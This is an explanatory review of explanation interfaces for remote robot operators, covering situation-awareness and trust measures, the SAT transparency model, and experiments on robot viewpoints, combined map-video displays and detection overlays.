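# Explanation interfaces for human oversight of robots

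## What a robot's overseer has to know, and how it is measured

Driverless cars, drones and exploration vehicles steer themselves most of the time, but many still have a remote operator who monitors them and can correct them, respond to their requests for input or take over. Operators seldom see the robot itself, so most of what they know about it comes through a screen. An explanation interface is a display, text or sound that conveys what a robot senses, what it plans to do or why it acts. Engineers build these interfaces hoping operators will understand the robot, trust it as much as its reliability warrants and step in at the right moments.

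*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), a simulator study, shows the overseer's job on a small scale. One operator watches two uncrewed ground vehicles cross rough terrain by separate routes. The screen shows both camera feeds and each vehicle's status and messages. At an "Obstacle" sign, a vehicle keeps its speed and its status stays "OK". At a "Caution" sign, it slows down, and the operator may drive it through faster or let it continue on its own. At a "Stop" sign, it halts and sends "Help requested" as text and sound, and the operator has to drive it. The vehicles also search for yellow cars beside the route. When one finds a candidate, it displays "Object Detected", pauses for five seconds and decides whether to flag it. It sometimes flags the wrong thing, so the operator has to check. Meanwhile,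 the operator counts people, bags and barrels in still images, a task the experimenters added as a distraction.

Even here the judgements are difficult. A stationary vehicle may be in its five-second pause or stuck until somebody helps. Both vehicles may need attention at once, because the experimenters timed a stop on one route to coincide with a caution sign on the other. The operator chooses at each moment whether to leave each vehicle alone, check it or take over. A needless takeover loses the benefit of autonomy and leaves the other vehicle unwatched, while failing to take over when needed leaves an error uncorrected.

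### What a screen can show

Displays for this work mix four kinds of content. The simplest is the raw camera image, which shows the scene in front of the robot but not what the robot has recognised in it. Another is the robot's detections, which designers often show as an overlay, meaning graphics drawn on the camera image, such as boxes around objects. An operator who has both can spot a pedestrian the software has missed, because the person has no box. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes a display of this sort used with a team of legged and flying robots that explored tunnels in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The rules allowed one human supervisor, who had a map from above, compressed image streams in which to look for objects, and the robots' own detections to approve or discard.

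*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, collects ways to draw a plan and the reasons for it, which photographs can't show. One control interface marks a possible route on the map with a dashed line, which turns solid when the operator confirms the route. Another design shows the operator why the software proposes a distant vehicle over a nearby one. Vehicles that would arrive sooner have larger icons, and each icon's opacity shows how well that vehicle suits the mission.

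Finally, a display can show how certain the robot is, for example by widening the margins around a projected path or colouring each source of information green, yellow or red according to its reliability. Bare numbers work poorly because their format affects how large a change looks. A rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same change written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks fivefold. Chen and colleagues recommended ranges and graphics over numerical probabilities, but acknowledged that the research did not clearly show which format was best.

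Unlike a camera feed, reasons on a screen can also be false. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that many explanations of modern AI systems come from a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Nobody can be certain that the approximation matches what the original system computed. An operator who reads "slowing for cyclist" learns something about the vehicle only if the cyclist caused it to slow.

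### Awareness and mental models

Researchers call an operator's understanding of the current situation "situation awareness". The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defines it as having three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. In the example of the two vehicles, an operator perceives that the left one has stopped, understands that it needs help and is not just pausing over an object, and foresees that the right one will reach a caution sign before the takeover ends. An operator can easily reach the first level without the other two.

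The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests all three levels with factual questions. The experimenter pauses the task, asks about the state of things just before the pause, and checks the answers against what was true. Dallas and colleagues paused each run five times and asked three questions about each vehicle, one per level. Each correct answer earned one point, for a maximum of 30 per run. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) compared augmented-reality and mobile displays for people working alongside a robot. Its questions covered whether the robot was getting nearer or farther, which way it was heading and which part of the room it would enter next.

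The pauses might disturb the behaviour under study. Endsley's 1995 paper *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* reported two experiments that tested this and found that the pauses were not intrusive. They are still impractical in very short trials, and they can't be used on real roads, where traffic can't be paused.

The common substitute is to ask people afterwards how aware they felt. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, people rate the demands of the situation, the attention they could supply and their understanding of it. The total is usually calculated as understanding − (demand − supply). The weakness of this method is that people cannot report what they failed to notice. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a direct comparison in which SAGAT captured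 what people knew, while SART reflected their confidence and their view of their own performance.

Wang and colleagues' experiment shows how hard a self-rating can be to interpret. Eighteen participants monitored a simulated car or drone for approaching hazards, using screens, a vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard, or both. They rated their awareness higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone. The vest may have given them more useful information, but the SART total can't show whether it did, because a fall in demand raises the total exactly as much as a gain in understanding does. Wang and colleagues therefore analysed the three parts of the rating separately.

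Situation awareness concerns the present moment, while a mental model is a person's longer-lasting working idea of what a robot can do and how it will behave. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) say that an accurate mental model allows an operator to understand and predict a system, and that it forms at the first stage of trust. A display can help with one and not the other. From a "Stopped" label, for example, an operator learns that the vehicle has stopped but not on what sort of terrain it tends to stop. To test a mental model, an experimenter can take the explanations away and ask the person to predict what the robot will do in a new case, or to solve new cases unaided.

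### Trust and reliance

The standard account of trust in machines comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting, checking or overriding the system's output. Beliefs about the system shape the person's trust, which shapes their intentions, and they act on those intentions if circumstances allow.

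Circumstances often keep operators from acting on their trust or distrust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it. Another may distrust a vehicle but leave it alone because a second vehicle is in worse trouble. A high score on a trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of what somebody will do.

An operator can over-rely on a system by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by overriding or ignoring it when it is right. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefits these could have brought. Lee and See therefore advise designers, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

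Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, either once for the whole system or after every case. The two methods can give different results. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to judge an AI system's readings of 15 skin lesions, and compared their ratings with how well the system had done on the cases they saw. Telling people about the system's limitations beforehand, with examples of small image distortions that changed its output, reliably affected calibration only in the case-by-case ratings. Calibration did not steadily improve as people saw more cases. Participants also struggled to separate how much they trusted a reading from how accurate they thought it was, which suggests that finely worded trust scales may rely on distinctions that respondents don't make.

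Measuring reliance requires a record of behaviour. Experimenters log which recommendations a person accepts or rejects, how often they take over, and how long they look away from the robot, sometimes with an eye tracker. Looking away is ambiguous. Lee and See describe a cycle in which trust leads people to monitor less, and monitoring less lets trust grow. They also mention that an operator who seldom checks a reliable machine may be sensibly weighing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. Experimenters can interpret gaze only if they also know the robot's actual error rate and what else the operator had to attend to.

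### Why the right average is not enough

Calibration is how well trust or reliance matches what the system can do. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the machine as a whole. An operator with good specificity trusts the steering of the two ground vehicles but doubts their flags.

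To see why these additions matter, suppose a robot makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. Suppose also that an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation always finds the right action.

| | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 64 | 16 | 80 | 64 + 4 = 68 |
| Second operator | 76 | 4 | 80 | 76 + 16 = 92 |
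| Someone who accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

The first two operators each accept 80 of the 100 recommendations, the same proportion as the robot gets right, so both are perfectly calibrated on average. The first accepts 80% of the good advice and 80% of the bad, which shows no ability to tell them apart. That operator would do better by accepting everything. The second accepts 95% of the good advice and 20% of the bad.

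Chen and colleagues describe the same outcomes using signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to discriminate from a general readiness to say yes. Accepting correct advice is a hit, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. The index of discrimination, d′, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate after converting both to standard normal scores. It is zero for the first operator and about 2.5 (1.64 + 0.84) for the second.

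Their table of outcomes also includes a case that the calculation above assumed would not happen, in which the system is wrong, the operator rightly overrides it, and the correction is wrong too. This can happen with robots, as when a remote agent gave a driverless car the wrong answer about a school bus.

The second operator might also have reached the same 92 decisions with no robot advice at all. To check for this, many researchers have people decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and describes two measures that use this procedure. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when they were initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they were initially right and the advice was wrong.

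Suppose the second operator, deciding alone, would have been right in 70 of the 80 cases where the robot was right and in 16 of the 20 where it was wrong, for a total of 86. After seeing the robot's advice, the operator corrects 6 of the 10 mistakes in the cases where the robot was right, and keeps all 16 correct judgements in the cases where it was wrong. Relative AI reliance is then 60% and relative self-reliance is 100%. The operator makes 92 correct decisions in total, 6 of which are due to the robot's advice.

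These measures fit robot supervision imperfectly. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and 20 used novices. The operator of a moving vehicle doesn't commit to an answer beforehand. The vehicle carries on, and the operator often "accepts" its choice by doing nothing. This looks the same whether the operator has checked the choice or failed to notice it. Only questions such as SAGAT's, or a record of gaze, can begin to tell these apart.

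Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, also object to the calibration approach as a whole, because it assumes that somebody knows the right answer and that the options are fixed. They accept this assumption for well-defined problems but not for open-ended ones, where goals and alternatives are themselves in doubt. Robot supervision involves both kinds of problem. Whether a flagged car is yellow has a right answer, but two experienced operators may not agree on whether a vehicle should wait behind an obstruction, turn round or creep past it. An experiment that scores one of those choices as correct imposes an answer. The objection therefore limits what accept-or-reject scores can prove about such cases, but it doesn't affect their use for the many perception and planning errors that everybody would recognise as errors.

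### Why more information should help

Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model for deciding what to put on the operator's screen. Transparency here means how much of a system's sensing, reasoning and expected results the operator can see. The model sorts this information into three levels.

- Level 1 covers what the robot is doing: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
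- Level 2 covers why: its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it takes into account.
- Level 3 covers what it expects: the projected outcome, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those projections.

Under the SAT model, a stalled vehicle could report "Stopped, help requested" at Level 1, "Rocks block the lane and no mapped route goes round them" at Level 2, and "Passing on the left should take a minute, with some risk of getting stuck" at Level 3. These levels resemble Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they are separate aspects, whereas each of Endsley's levels builds on the one before. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

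Explanation interfaces are expected to let operators learn when a system is reliable by showing its state, reasons and projections. In earlier studies, operators had doubted automated systems because they could not tell what state the system was in or why it behaved as it did. With that information, they should trust the system to the right degree, accept its good proposals and override its bad ones, which should improve the joint performance of person and machine. The argument does not predict a general increase in trust, and Chen and colleagues state explicitly that a clearer view of an unreliable system should lower trust in it.

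Lee and See's review gives this reasoning some support. They divide the information that trust is based on into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), a division the SAT model also uses. In the experiments they review, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept using faulty automation when they knew about the fault in advance. If predictability matters that much, a display that makes failures predictable ought to help.

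Chen and colleagues also cited a study in which displaying the automation's reliability led to more appropriate reliance, and another in which colour-coding the reliability of each source reduced the loss of performance when the task became demanding. But in 2014 the full chain from display to performance was still a hypothesis, and they called for experiments. Later experiments tested the model's levels with simulated uninhabited vehicles.

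### Two ways it could fail

Additional information also takes time to read. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information displayed. They cite an air traffic control experiment in which showing uncertainty graphically helped, but adding a projection of the flight path did not significantly improve accuracy. Lee and See likewise say that the amount of information has to suit the time available for the decision. An operator with two vehicles and a side task has little time, and reading one vehicle's reasons leaves less for the other vehicle.

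*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, reports that full explanations lowered people's trust compared with no explanation, although the system deserved trust. Overload might be the reason, since the authors suspect that explanations lower trust when they are too long or too complex. An earlier study that they cite found people less willing to follow recommendations that came with explanations, and its authors guessed that this was because the explanations repeated what people already knew. Either cause could lower trust, so a drop in trust alone does not show which one was responsible.

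An explanation might also influence people regardless of its content, because they may take the presence of reasons as a sign that the system is competent. Surface features had similar effects in studies that Lee and See review. More realistic imagery made people rely more on a target-finding aid, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

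Empty explanations offer a direct test of whether satisfaction ratings reflect an explanation's content. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. After each practice case, one group received informative explanations, another received explanations that added no new information, and a third received none. Everybody then solved ten new cases without help. People rated the empty and informative explanations equally satisfying, but those given informative ones made smaller errors in the test than those given empty ones. Compared with the group given no explanation, they earned significantly more bonus money for accuracy, but the difference in the size of their errors was not statistically significant. The experiment did not ask people to accept or reject advice, so it does not show whether empty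 explanations would also have changed their reliance on it.

Other studies did record acceptance. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched to the system's suggestion 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. They behaved much like the first operator in the table. People with AI experience were harder to mislead.

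*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how such a pattern can be mistaken for success. Explanations raised the study's score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. When the advice was correct, acceptance rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. But the effect of explanations on acceptance did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice, and the authors warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. When most advice is correct, anything that makes people more likely to accept advice in general will raise the overall score.

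In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, yet the explanation made them more confident. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that participants looked at the explanations at the expense of the shift plan they were supposed to judge. Acceptance did not change significantly. The paper concluded that people used the explanation for reassurance instead of checking the plan. The equivalent for a vehicle's operator would be reading the vehicle's reasons instead of looking at the road.

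All of this evidence comes from AI advice, not from robots in motion, so it makes the competence-signal prediction plausible for operators but doesn't confirm it. The three accounts predict different results if the robot in an experiment is sometimes wrong.

| | Acceptance when the robot is right | Acceptance when it is wrong | Answers to factual questions | A further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
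| More information helps (SAT model) | Same or higher | Lower | Better | An empty explanation brings no benefit |
| Too much information overloads | May go either way | May go either way | Worse, or slower | The harm grows with more robots or less time |
| Explanation acts as a competence signal | Higher | Higher | No better | An empty explanation works as well as a real one |

Overload has no fixed direction in the acceptance columns because an overloaded operator may accept everything or fall back on manual control. It has to be detected separately, through workload ratings, slower responses, or missed events on the vehicle whose explanation the operator was not reading. More than one account can also be true at once, for instance if operators with too much to read stop reading and are satisfied just to see that reasons are given. If the robot never errs, the first and third accounts both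 predict that operators will accept more and trust more, so an experiment with a faultless robot cannot distinguish between them.

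## Experiments on seeing from the robot's viewpoint

To predict what a robot will do, an operator has to know what it can see. People tend to misjudge this because they start from their own eyesight. Human vision spans more than 180° horizontally, so someone at a table can see everything on it and much of the room. The camera on Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, spans 54.4°, which covers a strip just over a metre wide at a distance of one metre (2 × tan 27.2° ≈ 1.03). Other sensors differ from human senses in kind. A laser scanner can detect a person standing behind the robot but can't read a sign.

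According to *Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* (2023), a review of how robots use vision around people, users may assume that a robot can see everything around it. A robot that uses vision to interact can also seem more humanlike, and people who believe it perceives as humans do may trust it with more than it can handle.

Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, describe a case from an earlier study by one of them. A robot is tidying the middle of a table when a person watching a video at the right-hand end asks for a cup at the left-hand end. The cup is outside the camera's view, and the robot has been too busy to turn its head and add the cup to its record of the scene. Participants assumed that the robot could see the cup, and they wanted an explanation when it didn't hand the cup over. Turning to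 look might not have helped, because participants would also have been puzzled if the robot had searched the right side first.

An operator who assumes that a robot sees what they see may think it has decided how to respond to something it hasn't detected. Suppose a parked van hides a cyclist from a driverless car's sensors, but the operator can see the cyclist through a street camera. If the operator assumes that the car has seen the cyclist too, they may think it is holding its speed because it plans to go round, and wait too long to step in.

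### Guessing what a robot knows

In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) studied what they call the "perceptual belief problem", the difficulty people have in working out what a robot knows or believes about its surroundings from what it perceives. They ran four experiments with 155 people, using a false-belief task, a test that psychologists have also given to two-year-olds. In this task, somebody moves an object while another character may or may not be able to see, and the viewer has to predict where that character will think the object is. Viewers don't need to say anything, because they tend to glance at the place where they expect the next action, and an eye tracker records the glance.

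Viewers watched a video of the robot Pepper facing two baskets. An experimenter put a ball in the left basket, drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the right basket. The robot then had to point to the ball with one of its arms. A glance at the left arm meant the viewer thought Pepper had missed the move, and a glance at the right arm meant the viewer thought Pepper knew about it. In warm-up trials, 20 of 22 glances went to the correct arm, so viewers expected the robot to see the ball and point to it correctly.

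In the first experiment, 30 people saw an opaque curtain and another 30 saw a transparent one. With the opaque curtain, 11 of 13 glances (85%) went to the left arm. Viewers assumed that Pepper, like a person, couldn't see through cloth. With the transparent curtain, 4 of 10 glances went left and 6 went right, which is no better than chance. People were fairly sure that the robot couldn't see more than a human can, but unsure whether it could see as much.

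How many of these predictions are wrong depends on the robot's abilities. Pepper had no working vision in the videos. If it had a sensor that could see through cloth, 85% of the predictions about the opaque curtain would have been wrong.

In the second experiment, 30 new viewers saw a scene with an opaque curtain and containers that made distinctive noises, so a person behind the curtain could have followed the ball by ear. Thellman and Ziemke concluded that all eight viewers who glanced at an arm expected Pepper to have heard the move. But their paper contradicts itself. It reports that all eight glanced left, which under its scoring scheme means they expected Pepper to have missed the move. Until someone resolves this using the public data, the experiment is weak evidence for either conclusion.

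The third experiment tested whether people's predictions improved as they watched the robot. The 60 viewers from the first experiment continued for five trials, and the robot always defied human expectations. It pointed to the ball correctly behind the opaque curtain and got the answer wrong behind the transparent one. Correct predictions rose from 26% on the first trial to 64% on the second, then to 73%, 75% and 69%. Most of the gain came after people had seen the robot answer once, and about three in ten predictions were still wrong at the end. Viewers may also have learned a simpler rule than what the robot could see, such as "this robot always gets it right", which would have produced the same glances.

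In the fourth experiment, 32 viewers read a sentence or two about the robot's abilities before each of three trials, for example that it "CAN see through structures that are non-transparent to humans". Another 33 read nothing. The informed group made 24 correct predictions out of 38 (63%) and the other group 16 out of 36 (44%), a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.106). Thellman and Ziemke took this as a sign that verbal information may be of limited value, which seems too pessimistic. A gain of 19 percentage points would be worth having, and the experiment was too small to confirm or exclude it. The information did help significantly on the opaque-curtain trial, by 42 points. The comparison with the third experiment, in which people learned by watching, is also uneven, because the robot's abilities stayed the same throughout that experiment but changed with every trial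 of the fourth.

All four experiments had too little data. Viewers glanced at either arm in only about 38% of trials, so samples of 30 people yielded just 8, 10 or 13 predictions. The transparent-curtain experiment could reliably have detected only a very large effect. The experiments also used a single humanoid robot, whose face and arms may lead viewers to compare it with people. An operator watching a wheeled vehicle on a map might make different assumptions.

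### Marking the edges of the robot's view

A designer can also show people the limits of the robot's vision instead of describing them. Wang and colleagues built four indicators of these limits for the Pepper robot in augmented reality, which adds graphics to the real scene through a headset. They ordered the designs by distance from the robot's eyes.

- The first made the eye sockets look deeper, so that their rims would block any view wider than the camera's. Given the 54.4° view, the centre of the eye has to sit almost as far back as the socket is wide.
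- The second put small blocks beside the eyes, like a horse's blinkers.
- The third extended those blocks from the eyes all the way to the table.
- The fourth placed blocks on the table itself, at the edges of what the camera covered.

Forty-one people, aged 18 to 30, assembled a model aeroplane from parts and tools on a table in front of the Pepper robot. For each item they needed, they judged whether the robot could see it. If they thought it could, they asked the robot to hand it over. Otherwise, they said they would fetch it themselves. The experimenters never told them whether their judgments were right. Everyone worked without an indicator and with each of the two designs nearest the eyes, in varying order. They then worked with one of the two designs that reached the table.

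| Display | Correct judgements | Mean time (seconds) | Mean confidence (1–7) | Confidence of those who were wrong | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No indicator | 66% | 9.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 24 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 25 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 23 |
| Blocks from eyes to table | 81% | 6.6 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 23 |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 11.4 | 5.9 | Not reported (one person) | 20 |

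Without help, about a third of people were wrong about what the robot could see. Blocks beside the eyes hardly changed that, probably because people still had to work out where the edge of the view would fall on the table. Blocks on the table removed that step. The success of the eye sockets surprised Wang and colleagues, who suggest that people could imagine the narrowed view by comparing the robot's eyes with their own. A manufacturer could build deeper sockets into the robot, so nobody would need a headset.

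The percentages are less precise than they look because each person made only one judgement per display. A score of 95% means that 19 of 20 people were right, and 81% means that 17 of 21 were, a difference of three wrong answers. The follow-up tests compared each display with guessing, not with the other displays. The two designs that reached the table were always shown last, after people had three rounds to think about the robot's eyes. Blocks on the table probably work best, but this experiment can't show by how much.

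Confidence was high in every condition, and nearly as high among people who were wrong. With no indicator, those who misjudged the robot's view rated their confidence at 5.6 out of 7, against an average of 5.7 for everyone. Asking people whether they understand what a robot can see would therefore not have identified those who didn't. Workload was low throughout and didn't differ clearly between displays, so measuring it wouldn't have identified them either.

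The blocks that ran from the eyes to the table had the worst combination of error and confidence. People answered fastest with them, about five seconds faster than with the blocks on the table, and the four who were wrong averaged 6.5 for confidence. Their comments show that they took the blocks for beams coming out of the robot's eyes, because the headset can only add light to a scene and the blocks looked translucent. They concluded that the robot could see the tools under the blocks, when those were the ones it couldn't see. One of them thought that a "flare" had lit up the screwdriver. The same confusion could arise on an operator's map, where a shaded wedge may mean either "the robot sees this" or "the robot can't see this", so a designer would have to check which meaning people take from it.

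### Joining the camera picture to a map

Remote operators can't look at the robot's eyes or the table in front of it, so they usually see its viewpoint through video from its camera. But researchers have long compared driving by video alone to looking at the world through a soda straw. Operators lose track of how near the robot is to obstacles and have trouble judging the distance and size of what they see.

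Many interfaces add a map in a separate window. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, argued that this forces the operator to repeatedly rotate one view mentally to match the other. The map has north at the top, while the video shows whatever is in front of the camera. If the robot is heading south, pushing the joystick forward moves its icon down the map. If the camera points left, the picture slides sideways as the robot drives ahead.

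Their alternative put everything into one three-dimensional scene. The robot's map formed the floor, with obstacles rising from it. A model of the robot stood at its current position, and the live video appeared in front of the model on a panel that turned with the camera. The operator viewed the scene from slightly above and behind the robot. Nielsen and colleagues compared this display with separate windows in a series of experiments, some in simulation and some with real robots.

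| Task | People | Time: separate windows | Time: combined scene | Collisions: separate windows | Collisions: combined scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set route (simulated) | 32 | 249 s | 212 s | 237 in total | 30 in total |
| Follow a set route (real robot) | 8 | 553 s | 270 s | 83 in total | 6 in total |
| Explore and map a room (simulated) | 60 | 272 s | 178 s | 14.9 each | 5.1 each |
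| Find flags, fixed camera (simulated) | 88 | 249 s | 181 s | 11.1 each | 4.1 each |
| Find flags, movable camera (simulated) | 88 | 250 s | 157 s | 6.0 each | 0.6 each |

The figures for exploring a room cover only the people who finished. With the older display of separate windows, 17 of 30 people drove the robot into a wall and couldn't get it out, as did 9 of 30 with the combined scene. The comparison of finishing times therefore leaves out the worst failures.

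In the flag search, people who had separate windows and a movable camera stopped at each junction, turned the camera to look down the side corridor, centred it again and drove on. They covered less ground than people with a fixed camera but took just as long. In the combined scene, people generally kept moving while they looked sideways. They often didn't centre the camera afterwards, but they could still tell which way the robot was facing.

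The combined scene also made up for slow communications. In another experiment, 18 people drove with no delay between command and response, or with a delay of half a second or one second. They finished 27%, 26% and 19% faster, respectively, with the combined scene than with separate windows. They drove about as fast with the combined scene as they did with separate windows and half a second less delay.

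In the experiment most useful for designing explanation interfaces, twenty-four people drove through simulated mazes with a map alone, video alone or both. When the map and video were in separate windows, people were fastest with the map alone. They seem to have watched the video because it was there, although the map was the better guide. When the map and video were combined in one scene, adding the video did not hurt their performance. These results fit the prediction that extra information can overload an operator, and they suggest that the layout matters as much as the amount of information.

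The pattern changed when 21 people drove a real robot through the corridors of a university building. With separate windows, the map alone was now the slowest display, and people were as fast with map and video as with video alone. Map and video together beat either one alone only in the combined scene. Nielsen and colleagues hypothesized that the two compete for attention when shown separately and support each other when combined.

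The advantage was smaller in searches, where recognising things matters as much as steering. In a simulated cave, 18 people identified an average of 21.1 places in six minutes with the combined scene and 18.1 with separate windows. When the same people used a real robot, they didn't find more objects or finish sooner with the combined scene, but they spent 10% less time identifying each object.

In all these experiments, people steered the robot themselves, and at most it automatically stopped short of obstacles. The results therefore apply best to the moments when an operator has taken over. They don't show whether someone only monitoring a self-steering robot would notice its mistakes sooner with a combined scene. The display also changed several things at once, including the viewpoint, map alignment and video position, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of the view from behind.

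### First person or over the shoulder

In *Impact of Camera Perspective and Image Throughput on Human Trust*, Brewer, Guyton and colleagues (2022) set out to test the viewpoint separately, with people watching a robot without driving it. They used Spot, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, in the role of a military scout. One camera sat under the front of its body, 45 cm above the ground. A second sat 70 cm further back and 78 cm above the ground, tilted slightly down to give an over-the-shoulder view.

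About 40 cadets from the US Military Academy were to watch two missions from a command post, one through woodland towards an enemy building and one into a building with two civilians inside. Each cadet would see only one of the two viewpoints. One mission would appear as continuous video and the other as a still picture every two seconds, because streaming video from several robots at once drains their batteries, clogs the network and overloads the people watching. Beside the video, a map would show the robot's track, with a beige triangle marking the area its camera covered. After each mission, the cadets would answer questions about the tactical situation and fill in trust questionnaires.

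Brewer and colleagues expected the over-the-shoulder view and the continuous video to produce the best answers and the highest trust. They planned to collect data between January and March 2022 and publish the results by that July. No results appear to have come out, so the study is evidence only of what the researchers expected.

Brewer and colleagues asked a good question, whether soldiers can tell a robot that is working from one that has gone wrong. Soldiers who can't tell whether a fallen robot will get up by itself may waste time going to help it, or expose themselves to the enemy. But the missions the researchers describe include no malfunction, so even with results, the experiment could not have fully answered the question.

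They had some reason to expect the outside view to work better, because people in an earlier experiment had done better with it at some parts of steering a ground vehicle. Filthaut, Murray-Rust and colleagues also designed an outside view for supervision, using ideas from computer games. It is meant for astronauts in orbit who oversee a robot on the ground below and have to deal with its errors without help from Earth.

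An experiment with a Spot robot in an abandoned warehouse comes closer to real working conditions. In *The Cyber-Physical Control Room*, Walker, Gramopadhye and colleagues (2024) had 24 people drive the robot from another part of the building to find six objects, such as a fire extinguisher and a box of fuses. After finding each object, they had to locate a human teammate, who had moved in the meantime. All participants saw the robot's camera view and a live three-dimensional scan of its surroundings, with a model of the robot in the middle. Half used a virtual-reality headset, which let them walk round the scan while the video stayed in front of them. The other half saw the two views side by side on a flat screen.

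The headset group took 30.4 minutes on average and the flat-screen group 42.4. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.046), and times varied widely, especially on the flat screen. The headset group also saw the video in depth and used hand controllers instead of a keyboard and mouse, so better use of the two viewpoints is only one possible reason it was faster. Both groups had both viewpoints, so the experiment can't show which one is better.

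The search for the teammate is more informative about the camera. By design, the teammate always moved to a place that the camera missed, such as a closet or a side room. The laser scanner covered 360 degrees, so operators who watched the scan while steering by video could see where the teammate went, but those who relied on the video had to search.

### What the camera picture leaves out

A first-person picture shows when something blocks the robot's view. If a crate stands between the robot's camera and a fire extinguisher, the operator can't see the extinguisher either, whereas on a floor plan the line between them might look clear. The picture also shows where the camera's view ends. An operator looking through Pepper's camera would not have seen the cup, and might not have asked for it.

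Blind spots are harder to notice because nothing on the screen marks them. In Walker and colleagues' study, the teammate in the closet did not appear in the video. The video also leaves out the robot's own body, so the operator has to estimate whether the robot will fit through a gap, and a tilted image may be the only sign that it has fallen over. A low camera limits the view further. Spot's camera is normally at knee height, and Walker and colleagues' participants had to hold down a control to raise the view to their teammate's face. Parts of the robot can also block its camera.

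A view from outside brings the robot's body and surroundings back into sight, but what it leaves out depends on its source. Brewer and colleagues used a second camera to film the real scene. Nielsen and colleagues drew their view from a laser that scanned a single level a few inches above the floor, so a table would have appeared as legs without a top. They chose the height of the walls themselves. Such a view shows only what the robot has mapped, and an operator who takes it for a picture of the room may steer the robot into a shelf the laser missed.

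Neither kind of camera picture shows what the robot has recognised unless boxes or other marks are added, so an operator who spots a colleague in the video may assume that the software has too. The video can also lead the operator to underestimate what the robot has detected, as it did when the laser scanner had picked up the teammate and the camera had not. Sharing the robot's viewpoint could therefore strengthen the assumption, which Thellman and Ziemke studied, that the robot perceives what a person would. None of these experiments tested that possibility, because people did the recognising in all the driving tasks.

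## Experiments on marking what a vehicle has recognised

Most experiments on overlays that mark what the software has recognised involve driverless cars. They test how the marks affect people's trust in the car and their awareness of what is happening around it.

### From camera image to overlay

The simplest marks come from object detection. A neural network trained on labelled photographs searches each video frame for known types of object. For each object it finds, it outputs a rectangle, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The display draws every rectangle whose score passes a threshold, so a detection that barely passes looks the same as one with a high score unless the designer draws them differently.

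Engineers score the position of a box by "intersection over union", which is the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side scores (1 − 1/3) ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.5, which is a common pass mark. They also measure precision, the share of boxes that mark a real object, and recall, the share of real objects that have a box.

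Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian, to every pixel. The display colours the classes that matter, so a pedestrian appears as a red silhouette. Two pedestrians who overlap in the picture merge into one red patch because the method doesn't distinguish individuals. Instance segmentation distinguishes them, and panoptic segmentation combines the two methods.

The software uses the detected objects to estimate whether a pedestrian intends to cross or where a vehicle will be in a few seconds. The display shows the result as an icon above the pedestrian's head or a line on the road. It can also draw the car's own planned path as a line.

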